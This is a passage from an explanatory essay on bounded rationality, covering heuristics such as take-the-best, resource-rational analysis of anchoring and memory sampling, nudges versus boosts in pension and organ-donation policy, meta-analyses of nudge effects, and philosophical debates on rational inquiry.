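Other critics accept the results but question the explanation. Parpart, Jones and Love argued in 2018 that take-the-best and cue counting are extreme cases of a family of statistical methods, with ordinary regression at the other extreme. In their simulations, methods between these extremes always did best. They concluded that giving doubtful information a small weight is better than ignoring it.

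With two weeks of records, for example, the café owner could combine the Saturday average with the average of the other days, weighting them at 40% and 60%. The error would fall to 80, compared with 102 for ignoring the day and 200 for using Saturdays alone. But the owner would need some idea of how different Saturdays are to find those weights. A simple rule may still be best for someone who has no way to find the right weights, but that is a weaker claim than saying that ignoring information is best in itself.

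Researchers on ecological rationality also try to predict where a heuristic will succeed. One of their results is that when each cue's ideal weight is greater than the sum of all the weights after it, stopping at the first cue that separates two cities gives the same answer as weighing every cue. No method that adds up weighted cues can then do better. Suppose the ideal weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours Hamburg, the other three can add up to only 7 for Cologne, so they can't reverse the decision. If the first cue doesn't separate the cities, the second outweighs the last two in the same way.

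Even that condition does not guarantee success. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment of this type, in which the cues were unrelated to each other. Take-the-best had no bias there, but the version that recalculates validities still predicted better because it had less variance. In a second artificial environment, where the cues overlapped heavily, take-the-best predicted better.

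### How do people pick a heuristic?

If every heuristic works in some places and fails in others, a person with several of them has to pick the right one. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the collection an "adaptive toolbox", but the collection does not include a rule for choosing among the heuristics. If people had to calculate which heuristic would work best, they would face the same regress as someone deciding how long to think about how long to think.

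People can learn from feedback which method to use, without being told. Gigerenzer (2008) cites an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which people made 168 judgements and received feedback on each. Take-the-best, which relies on the best cue, was right more often for one group, while weighing several cues worked better for the other. The first group's choices gradually came to match take-the-best, and the second group's moved away from it. But the experiment gave prompt, reliable feedback, and people get very little of that when they buy a house or choose a career.

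People also need to learn the order of the cues, though the order may matter little, at least for cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried a version of the rule that consults cues in random order, and it scored 64.7% on average, compared with 65.8% for the original.

It is harder to show that people use these heuristics at all. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation assumed that people use take-the-best and measured how well it would work for them. Other evidence comes from people's choices in experiments. Todd and Gigerenzer write that at least 90% of people in them rely on recognition where it is a good guide. *Homo Heuristicus* goes further and treats fast, simple heuristics as typical of human judgement.

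*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes the evidence that most people use such heuristics and reanalyses the data on recognition. These data are hard to interpret, partly because different procedures often lead to the same choice. Someone who says that Munich is larger than Herne may recognise only Munich, but may also know that Munich has a famous football club and several universities. A researcher who records only the answer can't tell whether this person ignored that knowledge or used it. To find out, the researcher needs other evidence, such as which facts people look up, how long they take, or what they choose when recognition and knowledge conflict.

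### Designing a mind within its limits

Resource-rational analysis grew out of research in artificial intelligence. Leonard Savage, who wrote about the bet on a digit of π, wondered whether decision theory could allow for the cost of thinking "or would that entail paradox", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He suspected it would, but couldn't prove it. Researchers in artificial intelligence faced the same problem in practice, because their programs had to act before they had finished calculating.

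Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian defined it precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* in 1995. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. They contrasted this with programs that would find the right answer eventually. A chess program, for example, might be certain to find the best move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

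The main change was to optimise the program instead of each decision. Russell and Subramanian point out that working out which calculations would be most useful before a chess move is often harder than choosing the move. A designer can instead compare chess programs in advance and install a good one, which might look four moves ahead every time without calculating whether four is the best number.

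This avoids the regress for the machine, because the designer does the optimising. The designer's problem may still be very hard, but Russell and Subramanian solved it for a restricted class of programs, which they illustrated with an automated mail-sorting system.

They also found earlier examples of the idea in game theory. Players who can't count to 100 can sustain cooperation through a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Abraham Neyman stated a general version in 1985 for players with limited memory, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved it in 1994. Russell and Subramanian describe it as a result about bounded optimality, with memory as the scarce resource instead of time.

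In their view, Simon had described how real people and organisations behave but had not given a general method for designing a limited agent. He could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, such as the house sale, but did not compare satisficing agents with agents of a completely different design.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, applied the idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, then presented it as a general method for psychology. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, lists the procedures a human mind could plausibly run, and estimates what each would cost in time and effort. The predicted procedure is the one with the highest value of

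expected pay-off − expected cost of computing

The researcher then compares its behaviour with what people do. If they differ, the assumptions about the problem or the mind need revising.

Lieder and Griffiths recommend resource-rational analysis because an unlimited number of procedures could produce any given set of answers. They complain that researchers on bias often blame bounded rationality without saying which limit caused an error or how. They also note that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. Resource-rational analysis gives a definite prediction if the researcher has correctly listed the available procedures and the resources each one uses.

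### How many memories to consult

Suppose Mara wants to know which of two routes to work is usually faster. She can recall past trips, each of which has an independent 70% chance of pointing to the correct route. Psychologists call such remembered or imagined cases mental samples.

If she consults three and goes with the majority, she is right when all three point the right way or when exactly two do:

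0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The same calculation for five gives 83.7%. If the right answer is worth 1 to her, her pay-off after the cost of remembering is:

| Samples | Chance of being right | Pay-off at 0.03 a sample | Pay-off at 0.05 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.687 | 0.587 |

At the lower cost, three samples are best. At the higher cost, she should rely on the first trip that comes to mind, even though she will be wrong 30% of the time. A researcher who saw only her answers might conclude that she had ignored most of her experience.

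But this conclusion depends on which procedures the researcher includes. Mara could also keep remembering trips until one route leads by two. She would be right 84.5% of the time. She would need about 3.4 samples on average, because she would stop early when her memories agreed. Her pay-off would be 0.741 at the lower cost and 0.672 at the higher one, which beats every procedure in the table at both costs.

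If she can use this flexible rule, relying on one memory is no longer resource-rational at a cost of 0.05, though it may still be if keeping track of the lead takes too much effort. An analyst has to settle this by finding out what people can do and how much effort it takes them, not by mathematics.

The flexible rule is also a form of satisficing, since Mara has an aspiration level for how strong the evidence must be and stops when she reaches it. To prove that a lead of two is a good level, the analyst needs to know that her memories are right 70% of the time and how much time or effort each one takes to recall. Mara can follow the rule without knowing either number.

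### Anchoring

Resource-rational analysis of biases is best developed for anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from. Someone who doesn't remember when George Washington became president of the United States might start with 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move to a later year because the Revolutionary War had to be won first. People who do this usually stop before they reach the correct year, 1789.

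*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues, 2018) models a person as making a series of small adjustments to an estimate, each of which tends to bring it closer to what their knowledge supports. Early adjustments help more than later ones, but each takes about the same time. At some point the next adjustment is not worth the time, and a person who stops there will still be too close to the anchor.

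In a simplified version, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the person loses one point for each year of error. The first adjustment from 1776 saves 13/5 = 2.6 points, the second 2.1, the third 1.7, the fourth 1.3, the fifth 1.1 and the sixth 0.9. If the time and effort of each adjustment are worth 1 point, the person should make five and answer about 1785. If the person is in a hurry and that time and effort are worth 2 points, they should make only two and answer about 1781. The second answer is more biased, but the extra accuracy from continuing would be worth less than the time and effort it took.

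According to the model, then, people should adjust more when errors cost more and less when time costs more. Lieder and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, also published in 2018. They gave people an estimation task in which they controlled what people knew, and varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. In two experiments, people adjusted as the model predicted, whether they came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenters supplied it. The model also reproduced ten patterns from earlier research on anchoring.

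These results are good evidence that anchoring is not a fixed defect, but weaker evidence that people adjust by the best possible amount, because a satisficer could respond to the stakes in the same direction, as in the experiment on counting red and blue balls.

The model is also better at explaining where people stop than where they start. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Starting at 1776 makes sense because it is close to the answer, but the number on the wheel is unrelated to the question. An account of this result as the best use of limited resources has to explain why people can't easily ignore the wheel and start somewhere else.

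Belzil and Jagelka (2025) find that errors depend on how burdensome effort is and how much it is worth. Enke and Graeber (2026) suggest that people know their own preferences imperfectly because working them out takes time and effort. Both ideas also fit this approach, but neither shows that people reach the optimum.

### Simon's theory or the maximisation reading?

Lieder and Griffiths present their work as a more precise version of Simon's theory. They credit him with the idea that a rational strategy must suit both the environment and the mind's limits, and they treat satisficing as a rational response to those limits. They can also find support in a sentence Simon wrote in 1976, quoted by Russell and Subramanian, which describes the global problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

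Defenders of ecological rationality classify such theories differently. Gigerenzer and Brighton apply the term "optimisation under constraints" both to Stigler's search theory and to models that stop searching memory when the expected costs exceed the benefits. Todd and Gigerenzer share Simon's objection that the person would have to know in advance what further search would bring. By contrast, the stopping rule in take-the-best requires no calculation of costs or benefits.

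That objection works against a model in which Mara calculates how many trips to remember. It is weaker against bounded optimality, which only requires her to run a good procedure that evolution, teaching or experience may have given her. The psychologists who study take-the-best explain how people acquire useful heuristics in the same way, so they can't reject that explanation in principle.

A fielder catching a ball shows how close the programmes can be. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a heuristic for a ball that is already high in the air, in which the fielder keeps looking at the ball and runs at a speed that holds the angle of gaze constant. The fielder ends up where the ball lands without estimating its speed, spin or the wind. A resource-rational analyst could try to prove that no other procedure a human could carry out would catch more balls for the same effort. That proof would describe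 how well the heuristic performs without changing the procedure the fielder follows.

The standards still differ. In the house sale with four offers, the best fixed aspiration is roughly €163,000, and using €160,000 instead lowers the expected price by about €100. Remembering 163 takes no more effort than remembering 160, so only €163,000 is bounded-optimal among fixed aspirations, though Simon would have been content with either.

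Resource-rational analysis therefore recovers the part of Simon's theory that Stigler's model leaves out, the steps by which a limited mind reaches an answer. But it keeps the optimum as its standard, applying it to the procedure rather than the choice. Whether a theory can be written as maximisation is not a useful test of which side it belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even take-the-best can be represented in an extended form of expected utility theory that allows some considerations to matter infinitely more than others.

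One of the remaining empirical disagreements is whether people would do better if thinking and getting information took no effort. If heuristics are a compromise between accuracy and effort, removing the effort should not make good decision makers less accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite contrary evidence from experiments in which expert golfers, though not novices, putted better with only three seconds than with unlimited time. Researchers could look for the same effect in judgements such as the city question by giving people more facts and time and testing them on new cases.

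The two programmes also differ on what happens when the stakes rise. Someone who follows take-the-best strictly will stop at the first cue that separates two cities, whether the prize is €1 or €1,000. A resource-rational person will often check more cues for €1,000 if they are likely to improve the answer. An experimenter can test this by making people uncover cues one at a time and recording where they stop. If people uncover more cues when the prize is larger, a fixed stopping rule does not describe what they do, though they may still be switching between heuristics.

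Experiments can't settle whether an optimal procedure always exists. To calculate one, an analyst has to specify the situations a person might meet and how likely they are. Savage called a problem a "small world" when a person can list everything that might happen. Gigerenzer argues that many important decisions, such as whether to launch a new product, are not small worlds, and that nobody can give meaningful probabilities to events that nobody has thought of. A resource-rational analyst can reply by specifying a range of possible environments and looking for a procedure that does well across all of them, but that procedure is optimal only for the environments specified.

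## What each reading recommends for policy

Each account of bounded rationality gives a different explanation of what goes wrong when people choose, and that explanation largely determines which policy would help them choose better. Suppose Mara starts a job at a firm that pays into a pension for every employee who joins the scheme, but six months later she still hasn't joined.

### Three remedies for one pension

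On the maximisation reading, learning about the scheme would take Mara more effort than she expects it to be worth. The remedy is to make learning easier, for example by replacing an 80-page booklet with a one-page table of charges. In the phone-plan example, halving the effort needed to learn about the plans cut Mara's mistakes from 27% to 12%, without anyone telling her which plan to take.

On the irrationality reading, Mara would be better off joining and may even intend to, but she keeps putting it off. A clearer leaflet won't help if she never opens it. The remedy is a nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define in their book *Nudge* as a feature of the setting that predictably changes what people choose, without banning any option or much altering the financial incentives. For example, the firm could enrol Mara automatically and let her leave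 whenever she likes.

Under a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions, and the increases continue unless they cancel. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, report that employees who made this commitment went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 13.6%. These employees had volunteered, so the scheme might do less for others.

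If Mara's procedures suit some environments and not others, the firm can teach her a better procedure or change the environment. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call a measure a "boost" if it aims to improve people's competence instead of steering their behaviour directly. They sketch a pension boost that would teach simple rules in place of lessons on inflation and compound interest. One is the 1/*N* rule, which divides savings equally among the *N* funds on offer. The boost would also help people imagine their older selves. In experiments, people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves were more willing to wait for money.

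The 1/*N* rule also shows why the environment matters. If the scheme offers one share fund and one bond fund, Mara will put half her savings in shares. If the firm adds three more share funds, she will put 80% in shares under the same rule. A firm that teaches the rule therefore also has to consider which funds it offers.

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) trace nudges to the irrationality reading of Simon and boosts to research on simple heuristics. In practice the policies overlap. Sunstein replied that "some of the best nudges are boosts", and he counts warnings, reminders and clear labels as educative nudges. To tell the two apart, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose taking the measure away. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the change lasts.

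### Does nudging require irrational people?

Thaler and Sunstein's argument has three parts:

1. People make many choices that they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.
2. Somebody has to design the setting. A pension scheme must do something about an employee who returns no form, so some influence is unavoidable.
3. The designer can pick the setting that leaves people better off by their own standards, and anyone who disagrees can easily choose otherwise.

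Only economic man could meet the standard in the first part, so falling short of it doesn't make a person irrational. But Thaler and Sunstein draw a stronger conclusion, writing that research on bias has "raised serious questions about the rationality of many judgments and decisions".

The case for a default doesn't depend on that conclusion. Suppose Mara's scheme has two funds, only one of which suits her, and information costs 1 per unit. If the funds seem equally likely to be right, the best she can expect from reading is 0.62, as with the phone plans. Suppose the firm then sets a default fund that suits 80% of employees. If Mara knows this and has no reason to think she is unusual, she can accept the default without reading and expect 0.80. In this model no amount of reading would improve on that, so she maximises by following the nudge. Sunstein often gives the satnav as an example of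 a nudge, and nobody thinks drivers are irrational for using one.

The assumption that people are irrational matters more when a planner wants to move them away from a choice they have thought about. Mara might read the booklet and decide to save only 3% until she has paid off a debt. To say that she gives the future too little weight, the planner needs to know how much weight she would give it without bias.

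The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners don't know enough to correct people's biases. If an employee plans in January to save 10% and in June saves 3%, her inconsistency doesn't show which figure reflects her true preference. The planner would also have to know how strong her bias is and whether she already corrects for it, perhaps by overpaying her mortgage. Both will differ between employees.

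Thaler and Sunstein can reply that people who dislike a default can leave. But defaults work largely because people don't leave, so staying is weak evidence of approval. In the example, the 20% of employees for whom the default fund is wrong also accept it unread, and may never find out.

Educative nudges and boosts reduce this problem because they leave more of the decision to Mara, but a firm still needs a default. If it leaves out everyone who returns no form, it is also guessing what those people want. Rizzo and Whitman's objection is therefore a reason to doubt a planner's confidence in any default, including the traditional one.

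### How much nudges change

Researchers often report the effect of a nudge as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and reported an average *d* of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 puts the average person in the nudged group above about two thirds of the comparison group. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

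These averages are too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and leave out failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of this selection:

| Nudges | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
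| Changing how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Giving or reframing information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reminders and commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges in finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' article is stronger than their result. For all nudges together, the evidence was about evenly balanced between no average effect and some effect. When they used only the most precise estimates, it favoured some effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence that the average effect in finance was zero, which is discouraging for pension policy.

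An average is a poor guide when the nudges differ so much, as Data Colada argued about the original analysis. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and obtained averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but stressed how widely the effects varied. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism.

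Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the corrections. Although 91% of the published estimates are positive, two of the models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which implies many harmful nudges that researchers never reported. The same data could also arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates an average *d* of 0.37 among positive results, and expects 72% of the significant ones to be significant again if repeated exactly. But these figures exclude nudges with negative results, and a policymaker doesn't know in advance which those will be.

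Government trials avoid much of this argument. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the records of every trial by two large American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 academic papers. The academic nudges raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points on average. The government nudges raised it by 1.4 points, from 17.2%. Even an increase that small may be worthwhile, because changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing.

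The median academic nudge was tested on 484 people and the median government one on 10,006. In a small trial only a large effect reaches statistical significance, and DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics published trials with no significant result only about a tenth as often as trials with one. In their working paper they said that this selection could explain the whole gap in effect size. In the version published in 2022, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. They left out changes of default, so their figures are of little use for judging automatic enrolment.

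The measured effect of a nudge also depends on what researchers count as success. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed two trials of text messages encouraging more than 330,000 patients of a Californian health provider to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In the first trial, reminders raised vaccinations at that provider by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The increase was only 1.0 point when vaccinations anywhere in California were counted, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, which was not significant. Most of the extra patients vaccinated at the provider would have been vaccinated anyway, either elsewhere or a little later.

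The messages also worked better on people who had recently had a flu vaccine. Saccardo and colleagues found a similar pattern across 123 earlier trials, in which nudges had smaller effects on behaviour that was rare without them. This suggests that nudges mostly help people do what they already meant to do.

### Registered donors and actual donors

Organ donation is the most famous case for defaults. Under an opt-in law, people become donors only if they register, while under an opt-out law the state presumes consent unless they object. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) cite a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries in which consent averaged about 15% under opt-in and 98% under opt-out. But the 98% included everyone who had never thought about the matter, and in many countries doctors still need the family's permission.

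Dallacker and colleagues counted actual deceased donors in five countries that had switched to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. After allowing for existing trends, they found no average increase, either immediate or gradual. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out, though it treated the law as one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues reply that earlier studies of countries over time did not separate the law's effect from other changes, such as better transplant services.

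Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.2 per million people a year, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. They rose by about 5 per million in Argentina and Wales but fell by about 3 in England, where the switch coincided with the pandemic. Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. In a survey and experiments, Güntürkün and colleagues traced this fall partly to a belief that opt-out had already secured enough organs.

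England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that in England the share of families who agreed to donation when asked fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably didn't cause the fall in consent, and Jansen and colleagues point to declining public confidence in the health service.

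The Dutch government asked every adult to register a decision about organ donation and recorded those who didn't answer as having "no objection". Families refused donation in more than half of those cases. Among potential donors in intensive care whose registration status was known, the share registered as refusing rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Overall consent stayed at about 35%. Asking everyone had revealed many objections that people hadn't previously registered.

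An active decision seems to carry more weight than silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures from 2010 to 2012, when doctors recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often if a potential donor had registered. People who register may also have more willing relatives, so registration may not account for the whole difference. Still, a family can reasonably give little weight to silence under opt-out, because it could mean agreement, indifference or never having heard of the law.

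### Testing boosts

Some boosts have done well in trials. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a 2014 experiment in which Alejandro Drexler and colleagues taught accounting to owners of very small businesses. Some owners took a standard course, while others learned rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in two drawers and moving cash between them only with a written IOU. The rules of thumb improved the owners' financial practices significantly more than the standard course. In a 2001 experiment, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to turn probabilities into counts, such as 10 people in every 1,000, and found that they had not lost the skill after 15 weeks.

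Financial education in general has a much worse record. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Daniel Fernandes and colleagues found that it explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour, or a *d* of about 0.06, and that the effects faded with time. Supporters of boosts can reply that most courses teach facts instead of simple procedures, and Drexler's experiment partly supports them. But running a small shop, unlike saving for retirement, provides frequent practice and feedback. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff called their own pension boost hypothetical and did not claim that it would raise savings more than Save More Tomorrow.

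Boosts and nudges are hard to compare directly because they aim at different results. The philosopher Luc Bovens objected that a graphic explaining the benefits of breast cancer screening might lead fewer women to attend. Hertwig (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answers that the graphic was incomplete because it left out false alarms. If a woman understands the benefits and harms and then declines screening, a boost has succeeded but a nudge towards screening has failed.

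### Why people stay with a default

A default that works is weak evidence that people are irrational. Suppose a sensible employee has an 80% chance of accepting automatic enrolment and a procrastinator has a 90% chance. A researcher who thinks an employee is equally likely to be either should raise the probability that she is a procrastinator only from 50% to 53% after learning that she accepted.

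A failed nudge does not show that people are thinking clearly, either. An employee may immediately opt out of a default pension plan because she wrongly believes that she will lose her pension if she changes jobs. The default does not help her, but a sentence correcting her mistake might.

*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) sorts nudges by the mental process they target. It classes defaults as changes in effort and reports an average *d* of 0.58 for them, among the larger effects in the paper. If defaults work mainly by saving effort, their success fits the maximisation reading at least as well as the irrationality reading. But this classification doesn't establish why people followed the defaults.

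To find out why employees stay in the default fund, an experimenter has to test each possible reason separately. The firm could tell some employees that it chose the default fund at random, which would affect those who had taken the default as advice. Letting others switch with one click would affect those avoiding paperwork, and setting a deadline would affect those putting the decision off.

In 2009, Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a firm that had required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under an opt-in scheme, where employees who did nothing stayed out. Many people who stay out under opt-in have therefore not decided against a pension. They may be procrastinating, or they may be sensibly avoiding a form that the firm's rule made everyone fill in.

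## How to tell a limited procedure from an irrational one

Someone defending an employee who never joins her firm's pension scheme can always say that she was sensibly avoiding the form. If the form takes only two minutes, they can say she finds forms unusually unpleasant, and if she doesn't mind forms, that she had more important things to think about that month. This is a serious problem for people who take Simon's side. If they can attribute every departure from a norm to some burden or limit, nothing counts as irrational and everyone qualifies as boundedly rational.

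Someone defending an action as boundedly rational can adjust their assumptions about the person's limits, environment or goal. If a man storms out of a shop in a rage, they can suggest that he couldn't think clearly while he was angry, that shopkeepers in his town treat difficult customers better the next time, or that he cared more about his dignity than about the price. Watching him leave can't rule out any of these explanations.

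Simon required rational behaviour to come from "appropriate deliberation", and he accepted that people sometimes reason worse than they could. The objection that bounded rationality can excuse any behaviour therefore succeeds only if nobody can work out what deliberation is appropriate without first looking at what the person did.

### What makes deliberation appropriate

*Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) describes two main ways philosophers judge reasoning. In rule-based theories, good reasoning follows certain rules, such as those of logic or probability, while in consequentialist theories it tends to have good results, which may mean true beliefs or useful ones. Simon is closer to the consequentialists because he ranked procedures by how good their solutions are for the effort they require.

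Koomen (2024), in *Deliberating in the world*, argues that Simon and Gigerenzer both treat efficiency as an obvious mark of rationality and never explain why saving effort makes a procedure rational. Simon conceded that there can be "no ought's from is's alone". The fact that people satisfice, or that satisficing is quick, doesn't show that they ought to do it.

Koomen prefers the approach of the philosopher Jennifer Morton, who treats ways of reasoning as habits and judges each by how well it generally serves the person's ends. Efficiency then matters because people have other uses for their time and attention. A single bad result doesn't make a habit bad if the habit usually works. But the verdict depends on how broadly one describes the habit. Trusting first impressions may serve a manager well in general but badly when she interviews job applicants.

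It also helps to separate the standard for an answer from advice on how to reach it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the same axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct for children and adults, but a good teacher will use different methods with each. When Leonard Savage raised the problem of betting on a remote digit of π, he wrote that some departures from the standard set by his own theory were inevitable and "some even laudable".

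### Do the two camps disagree?

The long dispute between researchers on bias and their critics is partly about whether to judge people's answers or their ways of thinking. In *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002), Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued that the two camps scarcely disagree about how rational people are, if we set aside their more colourful statements. The critics they had in mind were Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby.

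In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, and they had to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. If the test catches every real case, then among 1,000 people it will be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are not, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 18% of those asked came close to this, and 45% said 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the question to use numbers of people, 76% of their subjects got it right.

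Critics of research on bias often cite the second result as good news about human reasoning. Samuels and colleagues point out that anyone who says a new wording improves people's reasoning also accepts that something was wrong before. As they put it, "If it ain't broken you can't fix it". Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people often judge well and that counting cases helps them.

Samuels and colleagues checked whether the two camps disagreed about people's judgements or the mental mechanisms behind them. They used four standards: the rules of logic and probability, accuracy in the conditions people now face, accuracy on the kind of information a mechanism evolved to handle, and being the best mechanism possible under its constraints. They found that the camps' central claims didn't contradict each other on any of the four. For example, even the best possible visual system would produce some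 illusions, so a list of illusions doesn't show that the system is badly designed.

Gigerenzer replied in 2024 that they had missed the point by treating the dispute as one about how often people make errors. He thinks the camps disagree about what should count as an error. Nobody can count errors without first choosing a norm, and he rejects many of the norms that Kahneman and Tversky used.

Gigerenzer is right that the choice of norm comes first, but rejecting a norm doesn't always excuse the people who broke it. He has argued, for instance, that on one respected view probabilities apply only to repeated events, so no answer about a single person such as Linda can violate the laws of probability. Samuels and colleagues had already replied that if a question about Linda's probability of being a bank teller is meaningless, people should respond with puzzlement, and those who give a number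 are still making a mistake.

There is little reason to dispute the norm in the medical case, because a doctor who tells a patient she is 95% likely to be ill, when the figure is 2%, will frighten her needlessly. But whether the doctor reasoned badly depends on what the doctor knew and had learned to do.

### Judging the inquiry and judging the belief

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad develops Simon's move from substantive to procedural rationality into a theory of how people with limited abilities should inquire. His summary, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, sets out two conditions. An inquiry is right if it promises at least as much value as any alternative, given all the person's evidence. It is rational if the person also pursues it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who hits on the best method by accident, as Mara did when she drove off in a fury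 and happened to take the shortest route, meets at most the first condition.

This theory excuses some biases but not all. Thorstad defends many cases of anchoring, on much the same grounds as resource-rational analysis. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* he says he might defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both assumptions save effort. But even if they were equally reliable, the second would risk much more harm, so the saved effort doesn't justify it.

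Thorstad also insists on judging an inquiry separately from the belief it produces. Suppose a woman selling her house asks one neighbour what it is worth, is told €190,000, and stops there because a professional valuation would cost too much. Stopping may be sensible, but it doesn't justify feeling certain of the figure, since one neighbour's opinion is weak evidence. Simon seems to have thought otherwise. The philosopher Jeremy Shipley writes in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a set of exchanges about the book, that Thorstad reads Simon as holding that a belief is rational if a rational process of inquiry produced it. Thorstad's separation is more useful here because an observer can accept the seller's reasons for not paying for a valuation and still criticise her confidence.

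Shipley supports the separation but adds that practical matters can affect how much evidence is enough. A seller might reasonably rely on the neighbour when choosing an asking price but want better evidence before borrowing against the house.

Alexandra Peláez, one of two more critical contributors to Syndicate, argues that inquiry has standards of its own. A man who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting his time, but he can still investigate it well or badly, depending on how he treats his sources and the evidence against it. Thorstad replies that this may be compatible with his view, because calling something good as an inquiry doesn't imply that anyone ought to carry it out.

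Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's theory is too demanding. If a rational inquiry must be the most valuable one available, people who read celebrity gossip are probably irrational, and so are most people most of the time. That would defeat Thorstad's aim of showing that many apparent biases are rational. Quanbeck instead proposes several standards, including one for gaining knowledge and one for achieving one's own goals. Thorstad answers that narrower standards can be even more demanding. A standard based only on gaining knowledge might require everyone to do as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, eating cold meals and reading while brushing their teeth. Thorstad also suggests that rationality could come in degrees.

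Quanbeck's standard of achieving one's own goals suits Simon's purposes better. Simon asked how people pursue the goals they have, and he would not have called a good-enough choice irrational just because a slightly better one was available.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

To judge whether people pursue their goals sensibly, an observer has to know what those goals are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot work this out from people's choices alone. The paper is about whether an AI system could learn what people want by observing them, but its result applies to any observer.

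Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limits. The observer sees only the behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would not help.

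Suppose a seller has offers of €150,000 and €170,000 and takes the second. The natural explanation is that she wants money and is perfectly rational, so she picks the option she values most. But she could also want to lose money and be perfectly irrational, always picking the option she values least. The offers would then be worth −150 and −170 to her, and she would still take the €170,000. Because the option that maximises *u* always minimises −*u*, a seller of either kind would make the same choice from every set of offers.

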